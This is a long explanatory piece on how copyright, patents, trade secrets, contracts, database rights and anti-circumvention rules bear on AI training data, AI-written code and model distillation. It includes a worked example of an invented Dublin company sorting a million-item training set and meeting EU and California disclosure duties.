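American copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which the applicant had listed a machine as the only author of a picture. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to make them its authors. Users can own the copyright in what they contribute themselves, such as passages they write or substantially change, and in their creative selection or arrangement of generated material.

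Blanchard set the requirements for version 7.0, reviewed the results and asked for changes, but he didn't write the code by hand. Most of that is closer to commissioning a program than to writing one, so his copyright probably covers little of the code beyond parts he edited himself or arranged creatively. He later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which doesn't even require users to keep a copyright notice. If nobody owns the code, he gave up nothing by dropping that condition, because he couldn't have enforced it through copyright.

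A lack of copyright matters more to a project that wants copyleft. Copyleft works because copying the code without following the licence infringes copyright, so if no one owns the copyright, the project has nothing to enforce. A software company has the same problem if agents wrote most of its product and a rival gets the source code.

In Britain, section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author, although the work may fail the originality test. The EU's test raises the same difficulty, so protection there probably depends on how much the programmer decided.

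Ownership and infringement are separate questions. A rebuilt program can have no owner and still infringe the original's copyright.

### Judging a rebuild

Someone who has to decide whether to use or distribute a rebuilt program can ask these questions:

1. **What did the agents read?** Ask for the session logs and the list of files, including files that subagents fetched. For each old file, check when they read it and who had written it.
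2. **Did the model train on the original?** For public code, assume that it did. Give the model the opening lines of the old files and see whether it continues them.
3. **How did the developer study the original?** Published specifications carry the least risk. Decompiling needs a defence, which varies by country, and the original's licence may forbid it.
4. **What matches?** Run two similarity tools with generated data left out, use the maximum as well as the average, and read every match. Discard those that the task or a standard dictated.
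5. **Is it a translation?** Compare how the programs divide up the work. If each old function has a counterpart in the new program, low scores are no comfort.
6. **What came along with the code?** Check screens, icons, help text and test files. Agents often use the old program's tests as a target, and those may have their own copyright and licence.
7. **Can the developer grant the licence?** A permissive licence works even if nobody owns the code. For copyleft, ask which parts a person wrote and keep a record of them.

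## Other rights over knowledge that copyright leaves free

Patents, trade secrets, contracts, database rights and rules about technical locks can restrict a method or a set of facts that copyright leaves free, so winning on copyright may not end a dispute. SAS lost its copyright claims against World Programming on both sides of the Atlantic, but an American court still awarded it damages, largely because of a licence agreement.

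Suppose a restaurant sells a walnut sauce whose recipe only the owner and two cooks know. The owner could try to patent the sauce or keep the recipe secret, but not both.

### Patents

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, usually for twenty years from the application. In return, the owner has to publish how the invention works. Others may learn from the publication, but they need permission to use the invention until the patent expires or a court finds it invalid.

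To be patented, an invention must be new and not obvious. In 1999 the US Patent and Trademark Office granted a patent on a sealed sandwich without crusts, then cancelled it after reexamination. The blogger's advice to salt leeks would not qualify because cooks have done it for generations. An inventor can apply for a US patent up to a year after publishing the idea, but in Europe publication usually rules out a patent immediately. The United States also restricts software patents. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court held that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable.

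Training a model on the text of a patent doesn't infringe the patent, because reading about a method isn't practising it. But if a coding assistant writes a program that carries out a patented compression method, the museum's programmer infringes by running it, even if she has never heard of the patent. Clean-room records don't help her, since independent invention is no defence. The company behind the assistant is at risk mainly if it knew of the patent and encouraged people to use the method.

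### Trade secrets

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law protects it against theft and breach of confidence for as long as it stays secret. Trade secret law doesn't stop anyone from inventing the same thing or working it out from a product they bought lawfully. A rival may therefore taste the walnut sauce and experiment until hers matches, but she may not bribe a cook for the recipe.

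Suppose one of the cooks posts the recipe on a forum and a crawler collects it. The cook has broken a confidence, but the developer is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, where the recipe came from. A warning from the owner won't help much if thousands of people have already read the post. In 2004 a California appeals court lifted an order against a man who had reposted a program for unlocking DVDs, because by then the program was probably too widely available to be secret.

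Someone who publishes facts one at a time may still have trade secret rights in the whole collection. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the federal appeals court in Atlanta let a trade secret claim proceed over the mass scraping of online insurance quotes. Any visitor could get a quote, but the defendants had allegedly collected enough of them to compete with the owner of the database.

### Contracts and website terms

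A contract can forbid things that no property right covers, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley (2025) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* how American courts decide who has agreed to a website's terms. Courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts by clicking a box. The Ninth Circuit doesn't enforce terms that are merely posted on the site, and it treats a notice beside a sign-in button as an intermediate case. The blogger's footer would therefore probably not bind a crawler's owner. When Meta sued the scraping company Bright Data, the judge held that Meta's terms didn't cover public pages that Bright Data had read without logging in.

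In the United States, a claim under a valid contract can still fail. State law governs contracts, and section 301 of the federal Copyright Act overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that concern the subject matter of copyright and assert a right equivalent to copyright. Federal courts have written more than 300 opinions on whether this preemption applies to contracts, according to *Contractual Control over Information Goods after ML Genius v. Google*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, and they have taken two main approaches.

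Most courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), from the federal appeals court in Chicago. Matthew Zeidenberg bought telephone listings on disc and sold access to them online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. After *Feist*, copyright almost certainly didn't protect the listings themselves. The court enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone.

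The federal appeals court in New York took the other approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a site where fans transcribe song lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics. The court held that a promise not to copy is equivalent to copyright, so federal law overrode the claim.

Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley argue that Congress left facts and methods free for the public's benefit, which would mean little if a website could restrict their use through its terms. Their argument is convincing for terms that every visitor has to accept, because those terms work almost like a property right. It is less convincing for a negotiated agreement, such as Moore's promise to return the restaurant's recipes in *Tomaydo-Tomahhdo*. Judge Alsup drew a similar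 distinction in 2024, when he rejected the social network X's claims against Bright Data. He thought that X's standard terms would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted.

Recent AI cases conflict too. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, the publisher of CNET and Mashable claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025 because it amounted to a complaint about unauthorised use of copyrighted works. In March 2026, however, a federal judge in California held that copyright law did not override Reddit's claims against Anthropic for scraping its discussion site. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* (2026), these included unjust enrichment and breach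 of contract, and the judge relied largely on Reddit's user agreement and technical safeguards. She sent the case to a state court, where the companies argued over preemption again in August, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026).

### The European database right

The United States has no separate right in databases, but the European Union has had one since 1996. It belongs to whoever invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents. The owner can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part, even if copyright protects none of the entries. The right lasts fifteen years, and a substantial new investment starts another term.

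Money spent on creating data doesn't count towards a database right. In 2004 the CJEU ruled against a British horse-racing body that had spent money drawing up its own lists of runners. A recipe site that spends its money on inventing dishes may therefore have no database right, while one that collects 100,000 recipes from old cookbooks and checks the quantities probably does. A carmaker has a weak claim over a list of its own part numbers, but a dealer who works out which of 200 manufacturers' parts fit which cars has a better one.

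Removing the prose from recipes helps a developer avoid infringing copyright, but not the database right. A developer that copies a whole collection and keeps only the ingredients and bare steps has still extracted a substantial part of it. The EU's text and data mining exceptions also cover database rights, so a company may copy the collection for training unless the site has opted out. A chatbot that gives one user one recipe probably takes too little to infringe, although repeated and systematic extraction of small parts can also be unlawful.

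*Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015) concerned a price-comparison site that took flight data from Ryanair's website. Its operator, PR Aviation, had ticked a box to accept Ryanair's terms, which banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. The Dutch courts found that neither copyright nor the database right protected the data. PR Aviation argued that the ban was void because the EU's database directive guarantees lawful users certain freedoms that a contract can't remove. The CJEU held that the directive's limits on contracts apply only to databases the directive protects, so national law decides whether the ban is valid.

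A company can therefore impose stricter contract terms on unprotected data than on protected data. An American court following *ML Genius* would instead strike down the contract because it gave the company control that copyright law denies it.

### Technical locks and robots.txt

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. A paywall that protects only ingredient quantities wouldn't qualify. But a paywalled recipe site also contains stories and photographs, so a developer that bypasses the paywall to get the quantities also bypasses the protection on those works.

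Ziff Davis doesn't usually put its articles behind paywalls. It used robots.txt to tell OpenAI's crawler to stay away, and alleged that OpenAI ignored it. Judge Stein dismissed this claim for two reasons. First, robots.txt doesn't control access, because a crawler can read the page without a password or other process. He compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Second, OpenAI hadn't circumvented anything, since disregarding a request is different from decrypting a file or hacking into a computer.

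Ziff Davis tried to amend its complaint to allege that OpenAI had encouraged publishers to use robots.txt, found that obeying it got in the way of its work, and reconfigured its crawler to ignore it. Stein refused the amendment three days after the first ruling, reasoning that robots.txt has no effect on a crawler unless the crawler's creator chooses to obey it. The ruling covers only this provision, but Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, expects scrapers to cite it against claims of trespass and unauthorised computer access too. In the EU, a site can use robots.txt to opt out of the commercial mining exception.

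Section 1201 also has exemptions, which American officials review every three years. They did not adopt a 2024 petition to exempt AI safety research, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers*. The next review is due in 2027.

### Distillation as a test case

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model.

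In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale. The agencies call distillation itself a legitimate and useful technique. They object to the scale, the extraction of proprietary capabilities, and the use of resellers that hide who is sending the requests, in breach of the American companies' terms.

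When American officials raised the issue in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. China's commerce ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026)). Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. Both governments accept the technique in principle, so the legal question is whether anyone has a right to stop a particular use of it.

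Copyright gives an AI company little help against distillation, because a model's outputs have no human author unless the user contributes enough to count as one. Patents don't fit either, and according to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the leading American labs haven't claimed that distillation infringes any. The remaining options are trade secrets and contracts.

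Sokhansanj thinks a trade secret claim against a distiller is very unlikely to succeed, because ordinary outputs are available to anyone with an account. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing argument that someone who takes apart a product studies what the owner sold, whereas a distiller extracts abilities that the owner offered only through controlled access. *Compulife* gives that argument some support, but the case involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of code.

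Sokhansanj accepted that the case would be different if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. Two months later, the agencies listed extracting chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes before answering, among the tactics they had found. A company's claim would be much stronger if it could prove that a rival had obtained reasoning the company hides from its customers.

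OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict by contract the use of outputs to build competing models. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost exactly the same situation as *ML Genius*, where a company used its terms to control the copying of text it didn't own. They also think courts are most likely to reject terms that ban competition, especially from companies that train on other people's work and call it fair use. Anthropic argues in the Reddit case that copyright law overrides a website's terms, and a broad ruling in its favour would weaken its own ban on distillation.

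A contract also doesn't bind a developer who finds the outputs in a dataset someone else posted. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that layers of accounts and intermediaries can make it hard to show who agreed to the terms. The American companies may do better with claims about how distillers gained access to their models. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren* (2021), breaking a website's terms isn't generally a computer crime, but Sokhansanj thinks using false accounts to return after losing access could be.

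### A sauce, a recipe and a program

The table assumes that the owner has done nothing unusual to protect each item.

| Right | The restaurant's secret sauce | The published leek tart recipe | What the date converter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Possible if the sauce is new and not obvious, but the patent would publish it | None: the method is old | Unlikely: converting dates is probably an abstract idea |
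| Trade secret | Yes, until somebody discloses it or works it out lawfully | None: she published it | None: the code is public |
| Contract | Binds staff who agreed to keep it secret, but not diners | The footer probably binds nobody | An open-source licence covers the code, but not a new program that does the same thing |
| EU database right | None: one recipe isn't a database | None for one recipe, but possible for a large collection that somebody gathered and checked | None |
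| Rules on technical locks | None: a locked drawer isn't covered | None: the page is open, and in the United States robots.txt isn't a lock | None: there is no lock |

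## Managing a training set of functional works

Sorting the leek tart page line by line takes a careful reader several minutes. A data manager may have a million items, so she has to make decisions about groups of similar items and keep enough evidence to defend those decisions. The work has six steps: classify the sources, record where they came from, choose a lawful basis for copying, cut down the copied expression, test the model's outputs, and keep records for regulators and courts.

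As an example, an invented company in Dublin, with invented figures, wants a model to help people cook, mend appliances and write software. Its manager has a list of a million items, made up of 400,000 recipe pages, 300,000 permissively licensed code files, 120,000 copyleft code files, 30,000 technical standards and 150,000 manuals. That is too few to build a general model, so the company will train an existing open-weight model further, in Ireland, and sell the result in the EU and California. The manager lists the items before downloading them because downloading is already copying.

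### Classifying the sources

The manager can classify whole websites and repositories, which takes less work, or single files, which is more accurate. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, used both methods to build an eight-terabyte dataset of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources. Their software searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons marker. On some of those pages the licence covered only a photograph, and the text was under ordinary copyright. The team therefore checked the 1,000 domains with the most text by hand and kept those that had put everything under an open licence. At ten minutes a domain, this check would take one person about a month.

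Classifying by source mislabels some works when one source holds several kinds. A code repository often includes a manual, and a site that posts building codes may print a publisher's commentary beside the adopted text. The manager will notice these errors only if she checks a few hundred random items from each group against their labels.

### Recording origin and terms

A licence has no effect if the person who granted it didn't own the work. Kandpal and colleagues call the reposting of copyrighted work under a false licence "license laundering". They left out several well-known datasets because of doubts about who had supplied the licence information. They also warn that the open licence on a large web collection covers only the collection, so the people who wrote the documents in it keep their rights.

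The Dublin manager drops 67,000 items at this step: 30,000 recipe pages on cloned sites, 25,000 manuals on file-sharing sites, and 12,000 code files whose own notices contradict the licence on the repository. For each remaining item, she records the address, the date, the licence, who stated it, and the site's robots.txt on that day. Recording these details takes almost no effort at the time, but she may not be able to reconstruct them two years later, because owners change their licences and sites disappear.

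Owners may also object after a dataset is released. The best-known code dataset, The Stack, comes from BigCode, an open research collaboration. Its first version held 3.1 terabytes of permissively licensed code, and its second has about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 languages, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Programmers can check whether The Stack includes their repositories and ask BigCode to remove them. Its first paper, *The Stack* (2022), says that people who download the dataset must agree to use the latest version, so that removals take effect.

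Few programmers used the process at first. *SantaCoder* (2023), which describes an early BigCode model, reports nine requests before the first deadline, covering 299 repositories, of which 138 were in the dataset. The dataset was new and many programmers had probably not heard of it, so the low number doesn't show that the rest were content. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), some programmers who opted out thought it was unfair to use their code without payment, or that BigCode should have asked first. The card also acknowledges that an author's request doesn't cover copies of the code in other repositories, which open licenses allow anyone to make.

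A recipe blogger's robots.txt file doesn't cover a copy of her site on another domain, so a crawler that obeys the file can still collect her recipes from there. The training set's manager therefore needs an address where she can send her text, and software that searches the whole corpus for it.

### Choosing a lawful basis

For the recipe pages and manuals, the Dublin company relies on the EU's exception for commercial mining, which excludes sites that opt out. Of the items still on the list, 40,000 recipe pages and 15,000 manuals carry an opt-out. A magazine publisher licenses 15,000 of those recipe pages to the company, and the manager drops the rest. Manufacturers also license 20,000 other manuals because they want the assistant to give correct repair instructions. The code's open-source licences already allow copying. The manager still drops 3,000 permissively licensed files whose authors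 have asked not to be included, though the law probably doesn't require this.

Copyleft code is a harder choice. Its licences also allow the company to copy the files internally, so the manager could lawfully keep all 120,000. The risk is that the assistant later reproduces a distinctive passage and a customer ships it in a closed product. The Stack avoided this problem by starting with only permissively licensed code. The manager does the same, but keeps 10,000 copyleft files whose owner also sells commercial licences. She loses a good deal of useful code by dropping the other 110,000, and the decision is more commercial than legal. A company with strong output tests could reasonably keep them.

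The manager keeps the 6,000 standards that their authors have released for free reuse, and buys a training licence for 9,000 more from one standards body. Another 4,000 have become law in at least one jurisdiction. Engineers read those and write down the limits and test conditions in their own words, which takes about eight months of one person's time at twenty minutes each. The manager drops the remaining 11,000 because their publishers sell copies only for reading. When a customer asks what a building code requires, the assistant should look up the current edition and quote it, because a model answering from memory may mix two editions.

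The country where the company copies the works matters most for the recipe pages and manuals. If it copied in Britain, where the mining exception covers only non-commercial research, it would lose 310,000 items that it can use in Ireland. If it copied in the United States, it could argue that fair use covers the 40,000 items it dropped because of opt-outs, but American appeals courts have yet to apply that defence to a chatbot.

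A company can avoid most of these questions by using only openly licensed text. Kandpal and colleagues tested how this affects performance by training two models, each with 7 billion weights, on openly licensed text from the Common Pile. The one trained on a trillion tokens beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half the tests, and by a wide margin on code. It did worse on two tests of everyday common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. The researchers connect the HellaSwag result to a shortage of personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies, which are the kinds of text a cooking and repair assistant needs. The Common Pile includes Foodista, a community recipe site, but most recipe writers never attach an open licence to their pages. The comparison models were already old in 2025, and a newer one of similar size, trained on far more text, did better than the Common Pile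 model on most tests.

### Removing duplicates and prose

Models are much more likely to reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data, so removing duplicates reduces waste and legal risk. Kandpal and colleagues treat two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of twenty consecutive words). A document of *n* words contains *n* − 19 of these runs, and changing one word in the middle alters twenty of them.

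A 500-word blog post has 481 runs. A clone with two words changed, far apart, still shares 441 of them (92%), so the software removes it. With three words changed, it shares 421 (88%), and the software keeps both versions. Cloned recipe sites often reword the instructions, so this test will miss many of them even when they copy the blogger's story unchanged. Comparing paragraph by paragraph catches the copied story, but it takes more computing and produces more false matches on phrases like "preheat the oven". On the Dublin list, duplicates account for 70,000 recipe pages, 90,000 code files and 20,000 manuals.

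The next step is to separate the methods from the prose. Many recipe sites publish their ingredients and steps in a separate machine-readable block for search engines, and taking only that block is quick. But if the blogger typed her remark about crying leeks into the steps, it will be copied too. The manager could instead have a language model restate each recipe in plain words. That takes computing time and introduces errors, such as 400 minutes in the oven instead of 40, so a program should check that every number in the original appears in the new version. The restated recipes are also synthetic data, which California requires developers to disclose. Kandpal and colleagues left out all machine-written text because it isn't clear who can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work.

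Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have gone further by training a model on data extracted from papers instead of on the text itself. *Working Group on Scholarly Content & Generative AI* (Schneider, Zimmerman and Curylo, 2026) describes their project, which used about 12,000 papers that reported how to synthesise metal oxides. People labelled the relevant details in some of the papers, and a neural network learned from those labels to extract the same details from the rest. The researchers then trained a second model on the resulting database, and it can propose recipes for materials that no paper describes. The second model learned from ingredients and conditions, which are facts, so it has no prose from the articles to repeat. The first stage still copied whole articles and needed a lawful basis.

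This approach suits narrow subjects where the important facts are known in advance. It would work well for oven temperatures but badly for repair manuals, where the useful part is often the explanation of a fault, such as why a valve sticks. The Dublin manager strips 60,000 manuals anyway and accepts that the assistant will be better at giving torque settings than at diagnosing faults. She has to strip enough to keep the blogger's jokes out of the answers, but not so much that customers complain the answers are thin.

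### Testing what comes out

A model trained on a clean corpus can still reproduce protected expression, because the open-weight model it was built from may already have memorised the leek tart story. The manager should therefore run the prefix test both before and after her own training, and compare the results with those for newer material. Suppose the finished model completes 210 of 5,000 code passages from the corpus, and 190 of 5,000 similar passages that programmers wrote after the training ended. The model probably completes most of the 210 because they are predictable, but somebody still has to read them all to see which contain protected expression.

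Filters can catch copied passages that the tests miss. GitHub's Copilot lets customers block suggestions that match public code, comparing about 150 characters, including the code around the suggestion. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims if they kept the filter on. Like a similarity score, the filter flags ordinary leap-year checks and misses a program translated into another language. Another setting shows the match and its licence and lets the programmer decide. This works better than blocking for code, where many matches are harmless. Blocking is less of a problem for prose, because a model can usually generate different wording with the same meaning.

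### The million items after sorting

| Group | On the list | Kept whole | Licensed for a fee | Kept after stripping | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe pages | 400,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| Permissive code | 300,000 | 195,000 | 0 | 0 | 105,000 |
| Copyleft code | 120,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 110,000 |
| Standards | 30,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| Manuals | 150,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
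| Total | 1,000,000 | 221,000 | 54,000 | 314,000 | 411,000 |

The recipe pages and manuals kept whole are openly licensed or in the public domain. Of the 411,000 items the company dropped, 180,000 were duplicates, so removing them lost almost no content. It dropped another 110,000 because of copyleft licences, 67,000 because their origin was doubtful, 43,000 because their owners objected and 11,000 because of the standards publishers' terms. The company pays licence fees on only about one in eleven of the 589,000 items it uses.

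### Duties in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining, and to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they trained on. The official template requires them to list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites, but not individual works. For models they put on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

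The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company for refusing to supply information, wherever the company is headquartered. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that even models a company never releases may be covered.

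The Dublin company probably falls outside Article 53. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The base model's developer does have these duties, and its published summary is the manager's best source on what that model was trained on.

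Providers can show that they have a proper copyright policy by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. Its copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reprints, commits them to:

- keep the policy in a single document and make named staff responsible for it;
- stay out of paywalled content and off sites that European authorities have listed as persistent infringers;
- obey robots.txt and other widely accepted machine-readable opt-outs;
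- take proportionate technical steps against infringing outputs, and forbid infringing uses in their terms;
- give copyright owners a contact point and act on their complaints.

The chapter states that signing the code doesn't prove that a company complies with copyright law. It also says that opt-outs still apply when someone else did the crawling, so a company can't avoid them by buying a ready-made dataset. The most useful clause for recipe writers may be the one that encourages signatories that run search engines to take steps so that opting out of training doesn't directly harm a site's place in search, though a blogger who depends on Google would need a firm promise.

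### Duties in California

California's law, often called AB 2013, applies directly to the Dublin company because it covers people who substantially modify a generative system as well as those who build one. Since 1 January 2026, section 3111 of the California Civil Code has required developers to post a high-level summary of their training data before offering a system to Californians. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether any of the material is protected by copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, how and why the developer cleaned it, and when collection and first use took place. The manager can write the summary in an afternoon because her records already contain most of this information, whereas without records she would have to guess at parts of it.

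It is unclear how much detail the state can demand. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" or include any compliance mechanism. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, expects the state to use its general law against unfair competition. OpenAI's summary covers all its systems together and names broad sources such as public material and partnerships, so a blogger can learn very little from it about her own page.

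xAI is challenging the law as compelled speech and says that even a partial account of its sources could help rivals. A federal judge refused to block enforcement in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November, and one of its judges asked where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by the end of November, so the duty remains in force.

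A second bill, AB 412, would have gone much further. It would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they trained on and give owners a way to find out whether theirs were included, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so it isn't law (LegiScan, *CA AB412*). In *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* (also listed under Techdirt's *ab 412* tag), Mullin (2026) had called compliance practically impossible, noting that the U.S. Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works and that software companies can register code without showing it to the public. This is a good objection to matching every file against the register, but a weaker one to answering an owner who sends in her own page, since the Dublin manager's software can search for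 it in seconds.

### Whether free material needs any of this

Nobody owns ingredient quantities or leap-year tests, so once the company has lawfully extracted 250,000 sets of ingredients and steps, copyright puts almost no limit on what it does with them. An engineer on the project might therefore call most of this work wasted effort, but he would be only partly right.

A crawler collects whole pages, including the stories around recipes, which copyright can protect. A database right or a contract may also restrict the use of a collection of uncopyrightable facts. California's disclosure duty applies even to a dataset that is entirely in the public domain, because the developer has to state that it is. Uncopyrightable facts can also be wrong. A site full of machine-written cake recipes raises no copyright problem if nobody owns the recipes, but a model trained on it will give bad baking times.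 The company can find and remove such a site using the same origin records that protect it in court.

The engineer's argument also leaves out the supply of new training material. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing a sharp rise in mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers. Blocking crawlers is a milder step than giving up writing, and the evidence that writers are stopping altogether is still mostly anecdotal. A model also doesn't need another recipe for leek tart. The danger is greater for subjects that change. Manufacturers will go on publishing manuals because they want to sell boilers, but an independent repairer who takes a new boiler apart and explains its faults may depend on readers for his income. If a chatbot gives his readers the answer, he has less reason to take apart the next boiler.

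### Payment, levies and credit

Existing licensing deals pay most authors little. Cambridge University Press offers authors a 20% royalty on AI licences. Schneider and colleagues calculate that if a $5 million deal covered the roughly 141,000 books the press published between 2014 and 2024, each book would earn its authors about $7. Journal authors generally get nothing. HarperCollins's three-year deal with Microsoft offered authors a few thousand dollars a book, but only for selected titles that the buyer wanted. A developer rarely needs any particular recipe page or code file, so payments for functional works are likely to be closer to $7 than to a few thousand dollars.

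A levy would remove the need for negotiations. India's committee has proposed one, and Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright* (2026) reports that the Parliament voted in March for new European rules, though it can't legislate without a proposal from the Commission. Suppose the Dublin company earned €50 million a year and paid 1% of it, divided equally among the 589,000 items it uses. Each item would bring in 85 cents, and a blogger with 300 recipes would get about €255. If the levy paid only for protected expression, she might get nothing, because the manager has removed her prose. Under such a levy, a recipe writer's claim to payment would weaken as developers took more care to respect copyright.

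Biga argues that lawmakers should stop looking for a balance, because easier access to data always means less direct benefit for its owners. His preference for easier access suits Meta, his funder, but the trade-off is real. For functional works, he does not say who pays for the facts themselves, which have no owner to compensate.

Many programmers would be satisfied with credit. Kandpal and colleagues note that naming authors is fairly simple when someone shares a dataset, but tracing a model's answer to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem. A chatbot that looks up pages as it answers can already name them, as Google does for some recipes, but that helps a blogger only if people follow the link.

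Charging for access suits recipe bloggers better than royalties or levies. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing a system that lets a website charge crawlers for each page. A blogger would be selling entry to her site, so she would be paid for her recipes as well as the stories around them, even though copyright doesn't protect her quantities. This wouldn't stop a clone from giving the same recipe away, and it works poorly against a search company whose crawler she can't risk blocking.
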